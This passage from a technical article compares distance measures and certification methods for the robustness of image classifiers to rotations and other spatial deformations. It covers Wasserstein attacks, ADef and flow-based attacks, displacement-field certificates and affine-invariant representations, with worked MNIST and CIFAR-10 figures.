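The Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the movement, as it should. But a ball large enough to contain a modest rotation also contains images that reduce accuracy far more. The attack by Wu and colleagues reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 1.4% at a radius of 0.3. A 5-degree rotation moves an image a Wasserstein distance of more than 0.3, yet an ordinary network tested by Hu and colleagues still classified 98.5% of digits correctly after a rotation of that size.

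Such a ball can also contain a different digit. Moving the left column of the bar's ten middle rows one pixel to the left and the right column one pixel to the right takes as much work as rotating the bar by 5.7 degrees. This opens a hole two pixels wide, which turns the 1 into a narrow 0. The output of a network that classifies both digits correctly must change somewhere between the two images.

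### Certificates for the Wasserstein distance

Wong and colleagues explain why the usual proofs fail for this distance. Moving all the brightness of one of the bar's 40 white pixels to the black pixel beside it gives a distance of only 1/40, or 0.025. Within that radius, any one white pixel can drop to 0, but they can't all do so at once. A verifier that stores one interval per pixel can't represent this restriction, so it has to allow for the whole bar vanishing.

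Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, obtained the first certificate by voting over random copies. They describe a change to an image as flows of intensity between neighbouring pixels. The smallest total flow equals the Wasserstein distance when C counts steps along rows and columns, so an L1 guarantee for the flows is also a Wasserstein guarantee for the image. Their program adds random flows with noise level σ and takes a vote. If the winning class has a share p, the guaranteed radius for straight-line distances is

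ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, this is 0.0055 pixels. Random flows do less damage than independent pixel noise, because the brightness that leaves one pixel arrives at a neighboring one. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, only flows across the edge change the total brightness, so the variance of that total is 40σ² instead of the 100σ² that independent noise would give.

The certified radii are still tiny. At the best noise level, the median was 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.00022 on CIFAR-10. Based on the distances that Hu and colleagues measured, the MNIST radius covers a rotation of about 0.13 degrees, and the CIFAR-10 radius covers at most a few thousandths of a degree. Levine and Feizi found that their MNIST classifier withstood attacks at about a hundred times the certified radius, but they used the original attack, which was later shown to be weak. *Wasserstein Adversarial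 Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports limited success with the same kind of smoothing on time series.

Training against Wasserstein attacks does little for rotation either. On CIFAR-10, the network Hu and colleagues trained this way was more accurate than an ordinary one after a 20-degree rotation (70.6% against 64.1%), but less accurate after a 5-degree rotation (82.8% against 91.6%). On MNIST, the network trained this way was less accurate at every angle tested. Hu and colleagues suggest that the distance should also limit how much the movements vary across the image, since rotations and shifts move neighbouring parts together. Such a limit would exclude the narrow 0, whose two halves move in opposite directions. They left the limit out because it makes the optimisation non-convex.

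### How far and how unevenly pixels move

Flow distances directly measure how far pixels move. A displacement field assigns each pixel an arrow pointing to the position its new value comes from. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) defines the size of a field as the length of its longest arrow.

Rotating an image by θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r · sin(θ/2), or about rθ for small angles. The corners move furthest, so a limit on how far any pixel may move allows only smaller rotations in larger images. The same is true of zooming by a factor κ, which moves the pixel by about r · |κ − 1|.

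| Image width | Longest arrow | Largest rotation | Largest zoom change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 1.5° | 2.6% |
| 28 pixels | 3 pixels | 9.0° | 16% |
| 224 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 0.18° | 0.3% |
| 224 pixels | 3 pixels | 1.1° | 1.9% |

Stating the limit as a share of the image width would remove this dependence on resolution.

The ADef program searches for a small field of arrows, one for each pixel, that deforms the image enough to change the network's answer. For each pixel, it multiplies the network's gradient by the slope of the image to find how moving the pixel would raise a rival class's score. It then smooths the arrows, scales them so that the rival's score should just match the current class's, and deforms the image. If the answer has not changed, it repeats the process. Most of the deformation happens along edges, because moving a pixel in a flat area does not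 alter the image and the arrows there are close to zero.

Alaifari and colleagues counted a deformation as a success if no arrow was longer than 3 pixels. ADef fooled two MNIST networks on more than 99% of the correctly classified digits, with longest arrows of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on average. For Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet, it succeeded on about 99% of pictures with arrows of 0.6 pixels, and the examples look unchanged. Networks trained against pixel changes were much harder to fool, with success rates of 7% and 20% on MNIST. For networks trained against ADef itself, the rates were 54% and 45%. Engstrom and colleagues found that this resistance did not extend to rotations and shifts in a comparable MNIST network. ADef follows gradients, so it may have missed some failures.

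The longest arrow takes no account of whether neighbouring pixels move together. If every pixel moves by up to one position at random, the picture becomes visibly ragged. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) therefore penalises unevenness. If pixel i moves by (Δu_i, Δv_i), the penalty, as *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) writes it out, is

L_flow = Σ_i Σ_j √((Δu_i − Δu_j)² + (Δv_i − Δv_j)²)

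where j runs over the neighbours of i. The attack minimises this penalty together with a term that rewards a wrong answer. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people judged the resulting images to be closer to the originals than those from attacks limited by a norm.

Rotating an image by an angle θ adds 2 · sin(θ/2) to the penalty for every pair of neighbouring pixels, wherever the pair lies in the image. Enlarging the image by 10% adds about 0.1 per pair, the same as rotating it by 5.7 degrees, so the penalty gives a natural way to compare the two. Its weakness is that it is zero for a uniform shift of any distance.

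### Certificates for displacement fields

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) combine both limits in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*. No pixel may move by more than δ in either coordinate, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in either coordinate. Their program first calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. When the images are greyscale and γ is unlimited, these intervals are exact, because every combination of values within them corresponds to some displacement field.

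To use γ, the program also encloses each pixel's value between two planes that depend on its displacement. In one example, the lead of the correct class is at least 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v, where v and w are the sideways displacements of two neighbouring pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5. If v and w can vary independently, the lowest value is −0.125, at w = −0.5 and v = 0.5, and the proof fails. If they can differ by at most 0.25, the lowest value is 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

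The table gives the percentage of images with a certificate at δ = 0.5. All three rows are for networks trained to be robust to pixel changes.

| Network and verifier | Any γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepPoly | 0 | 7 | 32 | 35 |
| MNIST, mixed-integer program | 76 | 85 | 88 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed-integer program | 34 | 42 | 47 | 48 |

The percentages rise from left to right because the guarantee covers fewer fields. Under a rotation by θ, neighbouring displacements differ by sin θ, so γ = 0.01 permits rotations of at most 0.57 degrees and γ = 0.001 permits less than 0.06 degrees. The last column is close to a guarantee for plain shifts of up to half a pixel. In the first two columns, δ is the tighter limit and restricts rotations of an MNIST digit to about 2 degrees.

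Ruoss and colleagues say that even small rotations need larger values of δ and γ than their method can handle, and they recommend tools such as DeepG for rotation alone. They attribute the large γ to a singularity at the centre of rotation, but the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by sin θ everywhere. Their definition also excludes fields that take values from outside the image, as a rotation does at the corners of a photograph. Their method would be more useful in combination with DeepG, to cover a picture that a lens has slightly distorted and a tilted camera has then rotated.

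Alfarra and colleagues' voting certificates for whole fields apply when the L2 norm of all the arrows together is within a limit. This norm also grows with the size of the image. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the fields within this limit may be too small to change the picture visibly.

### Turning one image to match the other

A distance can also ignore rotation completely. Schuchardt and colleagues proposed distances of this kind in 2023, which take the minimum over all transformations before measuring the remaining pixel change. For rotation, this gives

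d(x, x′) = min ‖g_x(θ) − x′‖ over all angles θ

Every rotated copy of x is then at distance zero, and the distance to a rotated copy with sensor noise equals the size of the noise. The distance is quick to compute, since it takes one comparison of pixel values per angle and no runs of the network. If the rotation uses interpolation, the distance is not symmetric, because rotating a copy back never exactly restores x.

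If rotating an image by any angle changes the network's answer, a perturbation bound with this distance is zero, whether the angle is 5 degrees or 150. The distance therefore can't rank networks by how much rotation they tolerate. It is useful for exactly invariant networks, because an ordinary norm bound then carries over. Suppose a classifier averages its scores over the four quarter turns of each image, which makes it invariant to them. If its answer holds for all pixel changes below r around x, it also holds for every quarter-turned copy of x with a pixel change below r, because turning the copy back only moves whole pixels and doesn't alter the size of the change. The argument fails for other angles because they require interpolation, which can alter that size.

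A distance that counts rotations as small suits tasks in which orientation doesn't matter. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of an insect, which is still the same insect after a 90-degree turn, and they require a robust classifier to give every rotated copy the same label. Cells under a microscope and aerial photographs are similar cases.

A distance that takes the minimum over all rotations fails for digits. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so the distance between them is zero, or close to it in handwriting. A classifier that tells them apart therefore has a bound of practically zero at every 6, and its correct answers count as failures. Restricting the minimum to angles of up to 30 degrees solves this for a single upright digit, but robustness under this distance cannot be required at every input. Six turns of 30 degrees lead from a 6 to a 9, each image at distance zero from the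 one before, and the classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way. Any global guarantee for a range of angles has the same problem, which is another reason such guarantees have to leave out inputs that the network classifies with little confidence.

### Representations that cancel affine changes

Instead of searching for the best match, one can describe each image in a way that no longer depends on how it was transformed. Beckmann, Beinert and Bresch (2025), in *Normalized Radon Cumulative Distribution Transforms for Invariance and Robustness*, do this for affine transformations, which combine rotation, scaling, shear and shifts. The calculation has four steps:

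1. Divide the image by its total intensity.
2. For each direction, add up the pixel values along parallel lines, as in computed tomography. This gives a one-dimensional profile of the image per direction.
3. For each profile, record the position below which 1%, 2%, 3% and so on of the intensity lies. Shifting the image adds a constant to these positions, and scaling it multiplies them by one factor. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread cancels both.
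4. Rotation now only changes which direction each list of positions belongs to. Taking the maximum over all directions, separately for each percentage, removes this last difference.

In the horizontal profile of the white bar, half the intensity lies at −0.5 and half at 0.5. Shifting the bar 8 pixels moves these positions to 7.5 and 8.5, and subtracting the mean gives −0.5 and 0.5 again.

Beckmann and colleagues prove that, for suitable templates, a flat boundary can separate classes that each consist of all affine copies of one template. The classes stay separable under further deformation as long as it moves no part of the intensity far. A variant that averages over directions also tolerates isolated noisy pixels, but it allows fewer affine transformations. They developed the method for watermarks in historical paper, which fall into many classes with few examples each and whose scans differ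 in position, size and orientation. They acknowledge that neural networks do better with enough training data.

The guarantee applies to a classifier that works on this representation. For an ordinary image network, all affine copies are again at distance zero, so a failure on any one of them reduces the bound to zero. The representation also discards proportions as well as orientation. Every filled rectangle is an affine copy of every other, so the bar has the same description as a square or a minus sign, apart from pixel effects.

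### What each distance lets in

A range of rotations contains only rotated copies of one image, but the images within a given distance of it include others as well, whichever of these distances is used. The distances differ widely in how much computation they take. In the table, n is the number of pixel values.

| Distance | Also counts as small | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Any short rearrangement of intensity, such as the narrow 0 | A plan with n² entries, or 25n with 5 by 5 windows |
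| Longest arrow | Local bending and ragged edges | Immediate for a known field, otherwise a search |
| Unevenness of the field | Shifts of any length | The same |
| Minimum over rotations | Turns by any angle, with added pixel noise | One comparison of pixel values per angle |
| Affine-normalised representation | Shear, unequal stretching and shifts | Sums along lines in each direction |

For an ImageNet picture, a full Wasserstein plan has billions of entries, and the 5 by 5 windows reduce it to about 4 million. The windows also prevent intensity from moving more than 2 pixels horizontally or vertically, so an attack using them cannot reproduce a 20-degree rotation of the bar, whose ends move by more than 3 pixels. For displacement fields, the verifier takes most of the time. On a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons, Ruoss and colleagues needed 446 seconds per image without a limit on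 γ and 1,168 seconds with one.

A distance that counts a rotation as small can also be small for images that no rotation produces. Including these extra images is useful when testing resilience to a warped lens or a crumpled page, but it distorts the result for a tilted camera, because the closest image that the network misclassifies may be one that no tilt produces. Fawzi and Frossard's geodesic distance avoids this by measuring only along paths of transformed copies of the original image, but it has to be computed separately for each image and family of transformations.
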